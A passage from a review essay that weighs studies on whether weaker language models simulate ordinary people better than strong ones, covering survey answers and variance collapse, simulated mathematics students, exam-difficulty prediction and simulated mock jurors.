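Even the best models did badly where post-training discourages an attitude. The top five often did worse than an even split across the answer options on questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellian attitudes, and on ratings of jokes. Scores also fell by 1 to 5 points when models had to simulate a specific group, and by about 10 when the group was defined by how religious its members were. These are among the cases where a proxy for ordinary people most needs to reproduce views that its developers did not want it to express.

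### A controlled test of scale

Models from different companies differ in much besides size. Ziems and colleagues therefore tested 85 base models that shared one architecture and one source of web text. These had between 0.2 billion and 12 billion parameters and took between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to train. For each level of computation C, the researchers took the best combination of model size and amount of text, and fitted the line

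log L = α + β log C

where L is the loss, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from what people did. A negative β means that more computation brings the model closer to people.

The tests used three kinds of data. For the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, the model had to match the answers of narrow groups defined by a combination of seven traits, including country, sex, age and religiosity. For Psych-101, it had to predict a participant's next choice in an experiment. The third test used a panel study that has followed the same Americans since 1986, and the model had to predict each person's answers in 2019 from their earlier ones. Loss fell steadily with scale in all three tests. Computation alone explained 85% of the variation in loss between models on the World Values Survey, 97% on Psych-101 and 88% on the panel study.

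These models are small by current standards. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 60,000 times as much computation as training the largest of them. To include larger models, Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 base models from seven families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and compared the models' simulations with their scores on general benchmarks.

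General capability explained 60% of the differences between models in how well they simulated Canadians, but only 8% for people in Myanmar and 6% for people in Pakistan. It tended to explain more for countries whose big cities appeared more often in the training text (a rank correlation of 0.8). A model can apparently improve greatly on developers' tests without learning more about people who seldom appear in its training text.

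That does not make a small model the better proxy for Pakistan or Myanmar. In the controlled test, more computation reliably improved the match for Myanmar too. Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times as much computation could bring the remaining mismatch there close to zero, but this is too hopeful because it assumes that the loss falls by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase. If the loss instead shrinks by a fixed proportion, as in the equation above, the same slope and increase would leave about a third of the loss.

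The best model in the panel study correctly predicted 65% of answers, and gaining another 5 percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much computation.

### Experiments where scale did not help

Psych-101 comes closest in this study to testing human error, since many of its experiments record how people learn, gamble and misjudge. Models improved fastest on simple learning tasks in which a person repeatedly chooses between options with unknown but stable payouts. For one such experiment, the best model predicted 72% of choices, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% would take about 40 times the computation.

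For at least a third of the experiments, they do not expect scale alone to help. In one of these, the payouts of different options were related, and people used their own rules of thumb to apply what they learned about one option to others. In another, participants chose between risky gambles. Risk aversion is hard to predict partly because the same person can measure as more cautious in one session than in the next.

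Small models may have failed to understand these tasks from the prompt. To check this, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on Psych-101, continuing their training on the experiments themselves. They then compared the models on five experiments where scale had made little difference and two where it had helped. Scale again helped on those two. Among the other five, larger models had a reliable advantage on only one, an experiment on how people differ in their preference for rewards now over rewards later. They had no reliable advantage on the other four, which included the experiment on risky choices.

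This is the clearest sign in the survey and simulation literature that increasing a model's size doesn't always help it learn how people err. It doesn't favour weaker models, though, because the 8-billion-parameter model was as good a proxy as the 0.5-billion-parameter one.

Ziems and colleagues tested only base models, while most researchers and vendors use chatbots. The results therefore do not show how a chatbot's fidelity changes with scale, since post-training could undo a base model's gains as a simulator. The study also covered only tasks with a short list of possible answers, because loss is easy to define for them. It did not cover interviews, conversations, free-text opinions, or lay raters' judgments about which of two long replies is better. Such a judgment has only two outcomes, but unlike a choice between gambles, it depends on reading and weighing long passages of text.

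### Socially approved answers

People often give pollsters the answer that sounds respectable. Models have a similar tendency, called social desirability bias, which might grow with capability if better models learn more thoroughly what their developers approve of. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) compared post-trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Each model answered ten ANES questions as each of 5,441 invented respondents, whose traits followed the survey's proportions.

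The larger Llama model's answers were closer to the public's than the smaller one's were. On a mismatch scale from 0 to 1, the 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 0.18, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 0.14 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.09. Chapala and colleagues also measured how much more than people each model leaned towards the approved answer, such as more public spending on health insurance. On a scale from −1 to 1, the smaller Llama averaged 0.22 and the larger one 0.12.

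The second figure makes the large model look more accurate than it was, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The model gave the approved answer too often on some questions and too rarely on others. For example, it supported gay marriage about 17 percentage points less often than the real respondents did. When direction is ignored, the average gap was 0.31 for the small model and 0.18 for the large one, so the large model was still more accurate. It had a different characteristic fault, which was putting too many respondents at the two extremes and too few in the middle.

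Chapala and colleagues then reworded the questions to ask what "this respondent" would think instead of asking for an opinion directly. The average gap narrowed for the small Llama and seemed to narrow for GPT-4.1-mini, though the GPT-4.1-mini result could be chance. It did not narrow for the large Llama. Every socially approved answer was also the more left-wing one, so part of the models' apparent preference for approved answers may be a political lean. Real respondents also adjust their answers to be more acceptable, so a model that matched the survey perfectly would reproduce what people tell an interviewer, which may differ from what they think.

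### Variance collapse

The most persistent fault of silicon samples is variance collapse, which means that model answers differ from one another far less than people's do. It still occurs in recent models. Lam and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey. The simulated averages were off by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and the answers had only 23% to 24% of the human spread. When asked to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable it is to claim benefits one isn't entitled to, real Singaporeans averaged 2.5, while every simulated respondent answered 1. On eight of the 27 questions, the model gave the same answer for every respondent. It kept about two thirds of the human spread only on homosexuality, which divides Singaporeans.

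*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) shows how much post-training contributes to the reduced variation in answers that might be attributed to greater model capability. It follows one 70-billion-parameter model through each stage of training, using 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey in twelve countries. The standard deviation of the base model's answers was 1.22 times that of human answers. This ratio fell to 0.59 after instruction tuning and stayed between 0.59 and 0.64 through the later stages. The model's size did not change, and the share of individual answers it got right rose by only about one percentage point.

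Among the post-trained models in the same study, the spread of answers had no clear relation to capability. GPT-4o kept 58% of the spread, Claude Opus 4 60%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 87%. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, kept 73%, more than most of the stronger models. But it was also the least accurate, getting 38% of individual answers right, and its distribution of answers was the furthest from the human one.

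Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, provide the best single comparison of model size with post-training. They tested each model in two ways on 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey. First, they had the model answer each question many times in free text as a survey participant, and sorted its answers into the survey's categories. Second, they asked it to state the percentage of people who gave each answer. The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers, so lower is better.

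| Model | Sampled answers | Stated percentages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.142 |
| Even split | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Larger models did better when asked to state percentages, and the strongest model did best by a wide margin. But when the models answered as participants, the smaller Olmo was closer to the public than the larger one, both before and after post-training. The Olmo result is the only one in these studies that seems to directly support weaker models.

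This is modest support. The larger size added 0.03 to the distance for the base models and 0.06 for the post-trained ones, while post-training added 0.12 at the smaller size and 0.15 at the larger. The comparison covers only two sizes of one family, whose post-trained versions come from slightly different releases. The smaller base model also beat an even split by only 0.02, but the differences it produced between groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, followed the real pattern (a rank correlation of 0.68) at about two thirds of their real size. The post-trained models exaggerated group differences, as stereotypes do, to about twice their real size.

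Some of the extra variety in base models is noise. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), an experiment in which models judged short descriptions of people and situations, post-trained models' answers varied less than people's. The base models gave many more invalid answers, and their valid ones were so unstable that the paper warns against reading much into them. The answers from Ziaei's base model varied more than the public's, but the model got fewer individual answers right than always guessing the most common answer to each question would have.

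### Restoring the lost variety

Sampling more randomly did little to restore variety in the post-trained model Ziaei tested, which had received further training on the survey. Going from always taking the likeliest answer to sampling from the model's full probabilities changed 3.7% of its answers and left the spread at half the human level. This suggests that post-training does more than sharpen a model's preference for its first choice. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the loss of variety through the stages of Olmo 3's training and reaches the compatible conclusion that the loss is in the model's parameters, not in the format of its reasoning. It also finds that the same training method removes more or less variety depending on the data.

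Training on human answers has had mixed results. After such training, Ziaei's best model got 58% of individual answers right, up from 50%, but the spread of its answers shrank further. For Nigeria it kept 11% of the human spread, compared with 70% to 87% for the rich Western countries in the sample. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), training on about 3,000 human answers brought the typical diversity of four models within 10% of the human level on three surveys.

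Ziaei's best model was trained to prefer a person's actual answer to the answer of someone with different traits, which favours the likeliest answer for each type of person. The other study trained its models only to imitate people's answers. Ziaei also tried plain imitation, on a smaller model, and the answers lost only a little variety. So variety seems to depend on what the training rewards, which a developer can change without making the model weaker.

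### Matching individual respondents

A simulated sample can have the right averages and spread but still contain unrealistic combinations of answers, such as devout churchgoers with the social views of young atheists. Ku and colleagues tested for this with a survey of 1,206 Taiwanese voters. They gave each model a person's answers to 28 questions and asked it to predict that person's answers to 14 others. They also supplied the overall share of people who gave each answer, which must have helped.

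Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters, got 52.1% right, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 120 billion, got 51.3%. Google's Gemma 3, also with 27 billion, got 47.6%, barely more than the 46.6% that comes from always giving the most common answer. A random forest, a conventional statistical method, got 58.3% after being trained on about 960 of the respondents.

Ku and colleagues conclude that size does not predict accuracy, and suggest that Qwen was the most accurate because it was trained on more Chinese text. Three models from three companies are too few to show whether they are right. Total parameter count is also a poor measure of gpt-oss's effective size, because the model uses only about 5 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token.

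Variance collapse was mild here. Qwen and gpt-oss kept about 85% of the human spread, Gemma kept 67%, and the random forest kept 72%. Part of the collapse comes from the task, because any method that makes its best guess about each person from limited information will give too many typical answers. Ku and colleagues also removed the models' safety training, which slightly increased gpt-oss's spread but cut Gemma's to 45%. Post-training does not narrow every model's answers in the same way, and undoing one part of it does not reliably restore variety.

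*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tests how well a sample of simulated people covers the combinations of answers that real people give. No language model, at any tier or reasoning effort, did this as well as a second human sample would. All of them also did worse than a simple statistical model that reproduces each question's answer shares and the correlations between questions. The statistical model needs human answers to start from, so it cannot replace a survey.

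### The survey case for weaker models

Survey evidence gives little support for using weaker models as proxies for non-expert judgment. A researcher who wants to know how the public divides on a question should ask the strongest model available to estimate the percentage giving each answer, since scale has helped most consistently with such estimates. Small chatbots are the worst choice because post-training has narrowed the range of their own answers and they lack the knowledge to estimate how other people would answer.

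The question is more open for a researcher who needs many separate answers that vary as people's do, for example to simulate a focus group. Base models produce this variation better than post-trained ones, and extra size has brought no clear benefit. Companies do not release the base versions of their strongest models, so the choice may be between a modest open base model and a much more capable chatbot. The base model could well do better, but because of its lack of post-training rather than its weaker capabilities. A larger base model, if one were available, might do as well or better.

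Opinion questions also barely test the central premise of the argument for weaker models. That premise concerns mistakes, and a researcher cannot mark someone wrong for thinking that immigration strengthens a country's culture. Only some of the experiments in Psych-101 test the premise, and in those a model's size often made no difference.

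## Human mistakes and model ability

Unlike most opinion surveys, exams and psychology experiments can show whether weak models make the mistakes that people make.

In 2023 Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had language models play human participants in classic experiments. The larger models gave implausibly exact answers when playing ordinary adults, a fault the researchers called the "hyper-accuracy distortion". Most adults have to guess the melting point of aluminium, and their guesses may differ by hundreds of degrees. A model that has learned the figure may answer 660°C for every adult it plays.

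That is a reason to distrust strong models in such roles, but it does not by itself justify using weak ones. A small model that never learned aluminium's melting point will also get it wrong, but its answer might be 50°C. Few people would make that mistake, because they have seen aluminium pans on a stove.

### Simulated mathematics students

School tests are useful for finding shared mistakes, because test makers record how many real students get each question right and which wrong answers they choose. For *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a government test given to a representative sample of US students in grades 4, 8 and 12. Ten open-weight models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, each simulated a class of 300 students. The prompt gave the student's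 grade and one of four skill levels, and told the model to forget that it was an AI. A quarter of the class was at the lowest level and 15% at the highest. The researchers then checked whether the same questions were hard for simulated and real students.

They also fitted an item response model, a standard tool of test makers that places students and questions on one scale. If a student has ability β and a question has difficulty δ, the chance of a correct answer is

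1 / (1 + exp(−(β − δ)))

This is the same formula the reward model uses, with the student and the question in place of the two answers. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly half the time, one who is a unit above it 73% of the time, and one who is two units below it 12% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded answers most likely. Because every simulated student answers every question, the fitted difficulties rank the questions in the same order as the share of wrong answers. Given one question that real students find easy and one that they find hard, the rankings from Google's Gemma models put the two in the right order 77% to 90% of the time.

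The highest correlations between simulated and real success rates were 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. These are probably a little too high, because they came from averaging three Gemma models that had done best on these same questions. The Gemma models are worse at mathematics than most of the Llama and Qwen models in the study, and Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models that struggle with the questions make better simulated students. The table gives each model's own score on the questions and its correlation with real students, averaged over the three grades.

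| Model | Questions answered correctly | Average correlation with real students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74% | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60 |

Across all ten models, skill at mathematics correlates with fit to students at about −0.3, which could easily be chance with so few models. Among the five Gemma models, the correlation is +0.96, and the models that are best and worst at mathematics are also the best and worst fits to students. The larger Llama model is better than the smaller one at both. Qwen2.5 is the only family where the weaker model fits students better, by 0.02.

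Comparisons between model families suggest that something other than ability affects how well a model fits students. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B are almost equally good at mathematics, but their correlations with students are 0.43 and 0.72. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B are the same size and fit students equally well, even though Qwen gets 93% of the questions right and Gemma gets 56%.

Model families may differ in how fully they play an assigned role. Llama 3.1 8B, playing a weak student, wrote that 2 × 5 × 8 is 40 but still chose the correct option. Gemma 2 9B, in a similar role, calculated 20 × 3 as 50 and reached a wrong answer because of that error.

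The correlations also depend on details that should not matter. When all 50 students in a simulated class shared a first name, Gemma 2 9B's correlation for grade 12 ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 depending on the name, a range as wide as the gap between the best and worst models in the table. The same model's correlation was only 0.31 on 150 questions from Eedi, a British mathematics platform.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

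A high correlation between a model's success rates and students' does not show that the model makes the same mistakes. Long calculations are hard for both children and small models, so a model's success rates can reflect which questions children find hard even when its wrong answers differ from theirs. Asked for 1/2 + 1/3, many children add the numerators and add the denominators, and choose 2/5. A model that makes an error partway through the calculation might choose 1/6 instead, even if it answers correctly as often as the children do.

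Acquaye and colleagues tested for this by comparing the wrong option that simulated students chose most often with the one that real students chose most often. The two matched on about 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Because only wrong options are compared, chance is 33% for questions with four options and 25% for those with five, and some of the models may have done no better than that. The researchers put chance at 25% and 20%, which counts the correct option as well.

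The weakest model made many more mistakes, but weaker models did not match students' errors more often than stronger ones. Across the fifteen combinations of grade and topic, the match averaged 37% for Gemma 3 4B, the worst of the ten models at mathematics, and 36% for Qwen2.5 32B, one of the best. This is the most direct test so far of whether weaker models err as people do, and its results are evidence against the idea.

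A developer who wants to know which false medical claims the public will believe would face the same problem.

### Hard for people, easy for models

People who know a subject well find it hard to imagine not knowing it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for a similar effect in 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5. They used questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the reading and mathematics sections of the SAT, a US college admissions test. They knew how hard each question was from the results of real test-takers. The models answered the questions and also rated their difficulty when given the correct answers.

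Models and people struggled with different questions. Li and colleagues fitted an item response model with the 21 models as the students. The resulting difficulty estimates had a rank correlation with human difficulty of 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for people, 70.4% were solved by over 90% of the models. The figure was 32.2% for SAT mathematics and lower for the two reading tests. Telling models to act as weak students usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

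Weak models also had unusual patterns of ability. Llama 2 7B got 71% of the medical questions right but only 23% of the SAT mathematics questions, about what guessing among four options would give, whereas nearly all medical students would do better than that in mathematics.

Weak models were also the worst at rating difficulty. Averaged over the four tests, the rank correlation with human difficulty was 0.04 for Llama 2 7B, 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for GPT-4.1, which did best. Much of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 seems to be noise rather than an effect of GPT-5's greater ability. When the researchers averaged each model's ratings over four prompts, one neutral and three that described students of different levels, GPT-5 rose to 0.47, GPT-4.1 to 0.51 and Llama 2 7B to only 0.08.

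Most models rated the questions they got wrong as barely harder than the ones they got right, and the two Llama 2 models' ratings had no relation to their own mistakes. This suggests that the models made little use of their own failures as a guide to where people fail, though a weak model could in principle do so.

Such ratings depend heavily on how a researcher asks for them. Acquaye and colleagues also asked models directly what percentage of students would answer correctly, and found correlations close to zero, including for GPT-4o. In the other study, GPT-4o's ratings of SAT math questions correlated at 0.55 with human difficulty. Seeing the correct answer and having to match only three broad levels of difficulty may both have helped. The near-zero results are therefore weak evidence that models cannot predict where students will struggle.

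### A middle level of ability

Medical exams also provide some evidence that moderately able models make the most useful simulated test-takers. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had 13 open-weight models answer questions from the US medical licensing exam and the equivalent exam for physician assistants. They recorded how much probability each model gave the correct option, not just whether it answered correctly. A model that gives the correct option 55% is less confident than one that gives it 99%, though both answer correctly.

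On the doctors' exam, probabilities from Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, correlated best with human difficulty, at 0.33. Mistral 7B reached 0.13 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b only 0.02. On the physician assistants' exam, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest correlation, 0.39. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a useful simulated examinee has to be good enough for its uncertainty to track real difficulty, but not so good that its confidence is high on every question.

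The suggestion is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and gpt-oss-120b may have done poorly for another reason. Reasoning models generated their reasoning before answering, and the researchers recorded the probabilities only afterwards. By then a model usually gives nearly all the probability to one option, however hard the question was. Within the Llama 3.1 family, whose models answered immediately, the 70-billion-parameter version did better than the 8-billion one on both exams.

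The researchers also had models judge difficulty directly, either by rating one question at a time or by saying which of two was harder. Newer and stronger models did well at this. Single ratings from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 correlated with human difficulty at 0.44 on the doctors' exam and 0.49 on the other exam. Li and colleagues, using questions from the doctors' exam, found correlations of 0.09 for GPT-3.5, 0.19 for GPT-4o, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for GPT-5. The prompts differed, but prediction seems to have improved steadily with newer models.

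Adding simulated examinees' answers to a model's judgments of which questions were harder raised the correlation by only 0.02 on one exam and 0.03 on the other, and either gain could be due to chance. So a researcher who already has a good predictor of people's errors may gain almost nothing from using models that make errors.

### Biases and everyday carelessness

Laypeople also make mistakes because of bias and inattention, which exams barely measure. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* compares 12 models with people on 30 tests based on 15 published studies. In one of these studies, people revealed more sensitive information when they had explicit control over which answers would be published. Each model simulated a sample of participants, and a score of 100 meant full alignment with the human results.

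Every model averaged between 50 and 64. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5 Nano, averaged 60.3, about four points more than the large ones. Most of that gap comes from GPT-4.1, which had the lowest average of all at 50.4, while GPT-5 scored 60.0. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first with 63.6, five points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. But scores had a standard deviation of 27 points across tests, so a different choice of 30 tests could easily move a model's average by five points.

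The scoring is also a problem, because a high score on the 11 tests of behaviour need not mean that a model behaves like people. The score depends on the ratio between two rates, such as the shares of people who disclose something on a casual website and on a formal one. A simulation in which the website makes no difference scores 50. A larger effect in the right direction always scores higher, even when it is far larger than the effect among people. If 70% of people disclosed something on the casual site and 50% on the formal one, a simulation with exactly those rates would score 54, and one with rates of 100% and 1% would score 100.

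Small models did best on questionnaires about attitudes, where GPT-4.1 Nano led with 78.6. When the personas included beliefs relevant to each questionnaire, GPT-5's score fell from 67.6 to 40.4, while GPT-4.1 Nano's rose slightly. Detailed personas tended to push models towards extreme, uniform answers, and the small model may have avoided this because the details affected its answers less. This lower sensitivity is useful in a proxy, but it is unrelated to sharing human mistakes. On the behaviour tests, which come closer to measuring such mistakes, the newer Gemini 3.0 Flash led by almost eight points.

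Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) provide better support for weaker models in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. They recreated 12 published experiments with ten models, using 6,588 simulated participants for each combination of model and prompt. Four of the experiments concern errors in thinking. In one, people prefer a sure outcome when the options are described as gains but a gamble when the same options are described as losses. In another, people's estimates shift towards an arbitrary number. The main score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that the simulated and human results support the same conclusion.

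OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.03 to 0.10 higher than gpt-oss-120b on these four experiments with every type of prompt. When the models were not told to play a person, Mistral Nemo scored highest, at 0.56. It has 12 billion parameters and is probably the least capable of the ten models. Random answers probably don't explain these results, because they would show no bias in either direction, although the score gives some credit for inconclusive results. These are the clearest signs in this literature that weaker models sometimes share human errors more than stronger ones do.

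The advantage is small, though, and it depends on the prompt. When the prompt included a detailed life story for each participant, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.67 on the same experiments and Mistral Nemo scored 0.61. Over all 12 experiments, gpt-oss-20b beat its larger version with three of the four types of prompt. GPT-5 Nano had the highest score of any model, at 0.59. No model was a reliable stand-in for people. When people showed an effect in one direction, the simulations showed no effect or the opposite effect half of the time. For example, when choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble, models often preferred the sure outcome whether they read about gains or losses.

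### Fit that rises and then falls

If weak models lack the knowledge to behave like people and strong ones are too accurate, the best proxies should be models of intermediate ability. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report such a pattern in *Is He Extroverted?*. They took 300 questions, such as "Would you marry me?", from sitcom scripts and had models name the missing facts about a character that would decide the answer. Agreement with human annotators rose with model size and then fell.

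The evidence for that pattern comes from only five models, and agreement changed with size in opposite directions in the study's two model families. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell from 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.31 for the 70B version, but rose from 0.39 for Qwen3 8B to 0.47 for Qwen3 32B. GPT-4.1 scored 0.37. The larger Llama's lower score doesn't seem to reflect greater insight, since 40% of the facts it named were attributes such as income or occupation, compared with 21% for the smaller Llama and 6% for the annotators. The task also has no wrong answers in the usual sense, and the annotators agreed with each other on only 59% of the facts.

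The evidence for a rise and fall is more convincing in judgments about games. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 121 two-player board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. More than 450 people who had not played the games estimated their outcomes and how fun they would be. For 78 of the games, the researchers could also estimate the outcome under perfect play.

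Among OpenAI's models, the fit to people's estimates of the outcome improved from GPT-4 to o1 and o3, which reason before answering, and then got worse with GPT-5. The fit to the correct outcomes under perfect play kept improving. GPT-4's estimates explained 38% of the variation in those outcomes when it wrote out its reasoning, o1's explained 50%, o3's 71% and GPT-5's 82%. People's estimates explained 62%, so the models came closest to people when they were roughly as accurate as people.

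This is consistent with the idea that a proxy works best when its ability is near that of the people it replaces, but it does not support using models far below that level. GPT-4 and other models that answered without reasoning made many errors, but their estimates were closer to one another than to people's estimates, even across companies, so these models seem to have shared mistakes that novices do not make. The decline among the most advanced models is also based on a single model, GPT-5. For ratings of fun, which have no correct answer, more advanced models were not consistently closer to people or further from them.

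Even if the fit peaks near human ability, a researcher could not use one weak model for every task, because a model's abilities are uneven. Llama 2 7B has far more medical knowledge than the average adult but is far worse at mathematics than most high-school students. It would be too strong to serve as a proxy for patients and too weak to serve as one for teenagers taking the SAT.

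## Simulated jurors compared with mock juries

Courts want the judgment of ordinary people for its own sake, whereas teachers simulate students' mistakes in order to correct them. Jurors have no legal training, and the public accepts their verdicts partly because they come from people like themselves. A panel of experts might decide cases more accurately, but it would lack this source of public acceptance. American judges also appeal to lay judgment in their own rulings when they ask how a "reasonable juror" would understand a piece of evidence, and they often answer from intuition.

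In a mock jury study, people read or watch a short trial and give a verdict. Researchers vary details such as the defendant's race to see whether the verdicts change. Lawyers use a similar method to rehearse cases, and several companies now sell them simulated jurors to use in place of people.

Jurors also have to follow instructions, especially the rule that they may convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. People apply that rule unevenly, so a model that applied it strictly would be a worse proxy for human jurors, even though it might make a better juror.

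### One trial in 24 versions

Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, repeated a mock jury experiment that Fraser and colleagues had published in 2023. The experiment used an eight-page transcript of a man's trial for sexual assault. Its 24 versions varied the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the time before anyone reported the assault (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model) each judged every version 32 times, which gave 2,304 responses. According to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*, the human jurors were 752 university students, so they were laypeople but not a cross-section of the public.

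| | Average estimate that he is guilty (0 to 100) | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 58.8 | 22 to 32, depending on the version |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 9.6 |
| o1-preview | 66.6 | 11.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 2.7 |

The models' average estimate, about 64, was a little higher than people's 59, but the models returned guilty verdicts only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. Sun and colleagues infer that the models applied a higher standard of proof, and some models did write that "not guilty" does not mean innocent.

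A rough calculation supports this. If each group convicted above a single cut-off and its estimates followed a bell curve, the cut-off would be about 60 for people and 70 for the models. The regression results show that Claude almost never convicted, and the calculation explains why. Claude put the chance of guilt near 62 almost every time, always just short of 70. The two OpenAI models must have convicted in roughly 30% of their answers. Claude's average estimate was within four points of the human average, but its verdicts were nearly unanimous on a case that divided the students evenly.

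### Spread and case details

Sun and colleagues write that the models varied less than a third as much as people, but this clearly holds only for Claude. The standard deviation for o1-preview, the strongest reasoner of the three, was 37% to 54% of the human one, which was the closest to human variety. If weaker models were better proxies, we would expect a weaker model to come closest.

The comparison is not fair, though. The human figures describe disagreement among people who read the same version, while each model's figure covers all 24 versions and so includes variation caused by the different facts. The number of accusers affected o1-preview's estimates most and Claude's least, which would make o1-preview's spread wider and Claude's narrower even if each model always gave the same answer to the same version. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model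 picks its words, to 1.0 for the OpenAI models and 0.5 for Claude. They gave the models no personas, so each model's 768 answers came from the same simulated juror asked repeatedly, and there was no reason for them to vary as 768 people's answers would.

The models' responses resembled the students' in two ways. Both groups judged White defendants more harshly than Black defendants, and both were more likely to convict a man with five accusers. For the models, five accusers multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 18.

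The defendant's job and the delay in reporting affected the models' verdicts but had no robust effect on people's. The models' odds of convicting were 1.25 times as high for the dentist as for the landscaper, and 1.6 times as high after a 5-year delay as after a 35-year one. Delay had the largest effect on o1-preview, though the researchers had hoped that better reasoning would reduce bias.

People may share these extra reactions more than the results suggest. Going from the shortest delay to the longest lowered the models' estimates by only about 3 points out of 100. With some 250 students per delay and a standard deviation of 22 to 32, an effect that small could easily have gone undetected in people. Models produce many answers that vary little, so researchers can detect much smaller effects in them.

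The effect of the defendant's job also depended on how the researchers presented the transcripts. When the models saw one transcript at a time, they rated the dentist guiltier than the landscaper on average. But when o1-preview saw two transcripts side by side that differed only in the defendant's job, it always picked the landscaper as the more likely culprit. Real jurors see only one version of a case, so the separate ratings are the relevant ones for a proxy.

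### Four versions of a confession

Sun and colleagues published only group results for the students. *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) matched each simulated juror to a real person. Harrington and Stillwell first asked chatbots to invent a realistic jury. The invented jurors included a 102-year-old who worked as a marine biologist and a DJ, and Michael Scott, the office manager from the sitcom *The Office*. They then recruited about 1,200 American adults eligible for federal jury service and gave the models these people's traits.

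The case concerns two men, George and William, on trial together for robbery. George has confessed to the police. The researchers took four versions of his confession from Supreme Court cases. One named William, another replaced his name with a blank, a third called him "the other person", and the fourth implicated him only by inference. Each participant read one version and rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely it made it that William was guilty. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then answered as each participant, given that person's sex, ethnicity, party, income and education.

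| | Average distance from the matched person's rating | Average bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

Claude underrated the confession, Gemini overrated it, and GPT-4.1 did neither on average. Harrington and Stillwell compare these errors with a human figure of 2.03 and conclude that even GPT-4.1 is less consistent than real jurors.

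That conclusion is too harsh, because 2.03 is the average distance between a person's rating and the group's mean. A program that always gave the mean would score 2.03 without any information about individual jurors. A fairer standard is the distance between two jurors who read the same version. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that distance is about 1.4 times as large, or 2.9 points. By that standard, GPT-4.1 was closer to its human counterpart than a second juror would have been, Gemini was about level, and only Claude was clearly worse.

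A model can get a small error on this measure by staying near the middle of the human ratings, so a small error doesn't prove that the simulated jury is realistic either. When the confession named William, GPT-4.1 gave a 9 for all 46 Black jurors, all 33 whose education ended with high school, and all 64 with incomes between $50,000 and $74,999. Harrington and Stillwell take this as a sign that identity dictated the answer. A simpler explanation is that the model gave nearly everyone a 9. Many groups would then have uniform ratings even if identity had no effect.

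Their evidence that the models exaggerated differences between groups is also shaky. In one passage, Gemini's simulated Republicans rate the confession 1.59 points higher than its simulated Democrats do, but in a later passage they rate it 0.17 points lower.

### An inference that one model did not draw

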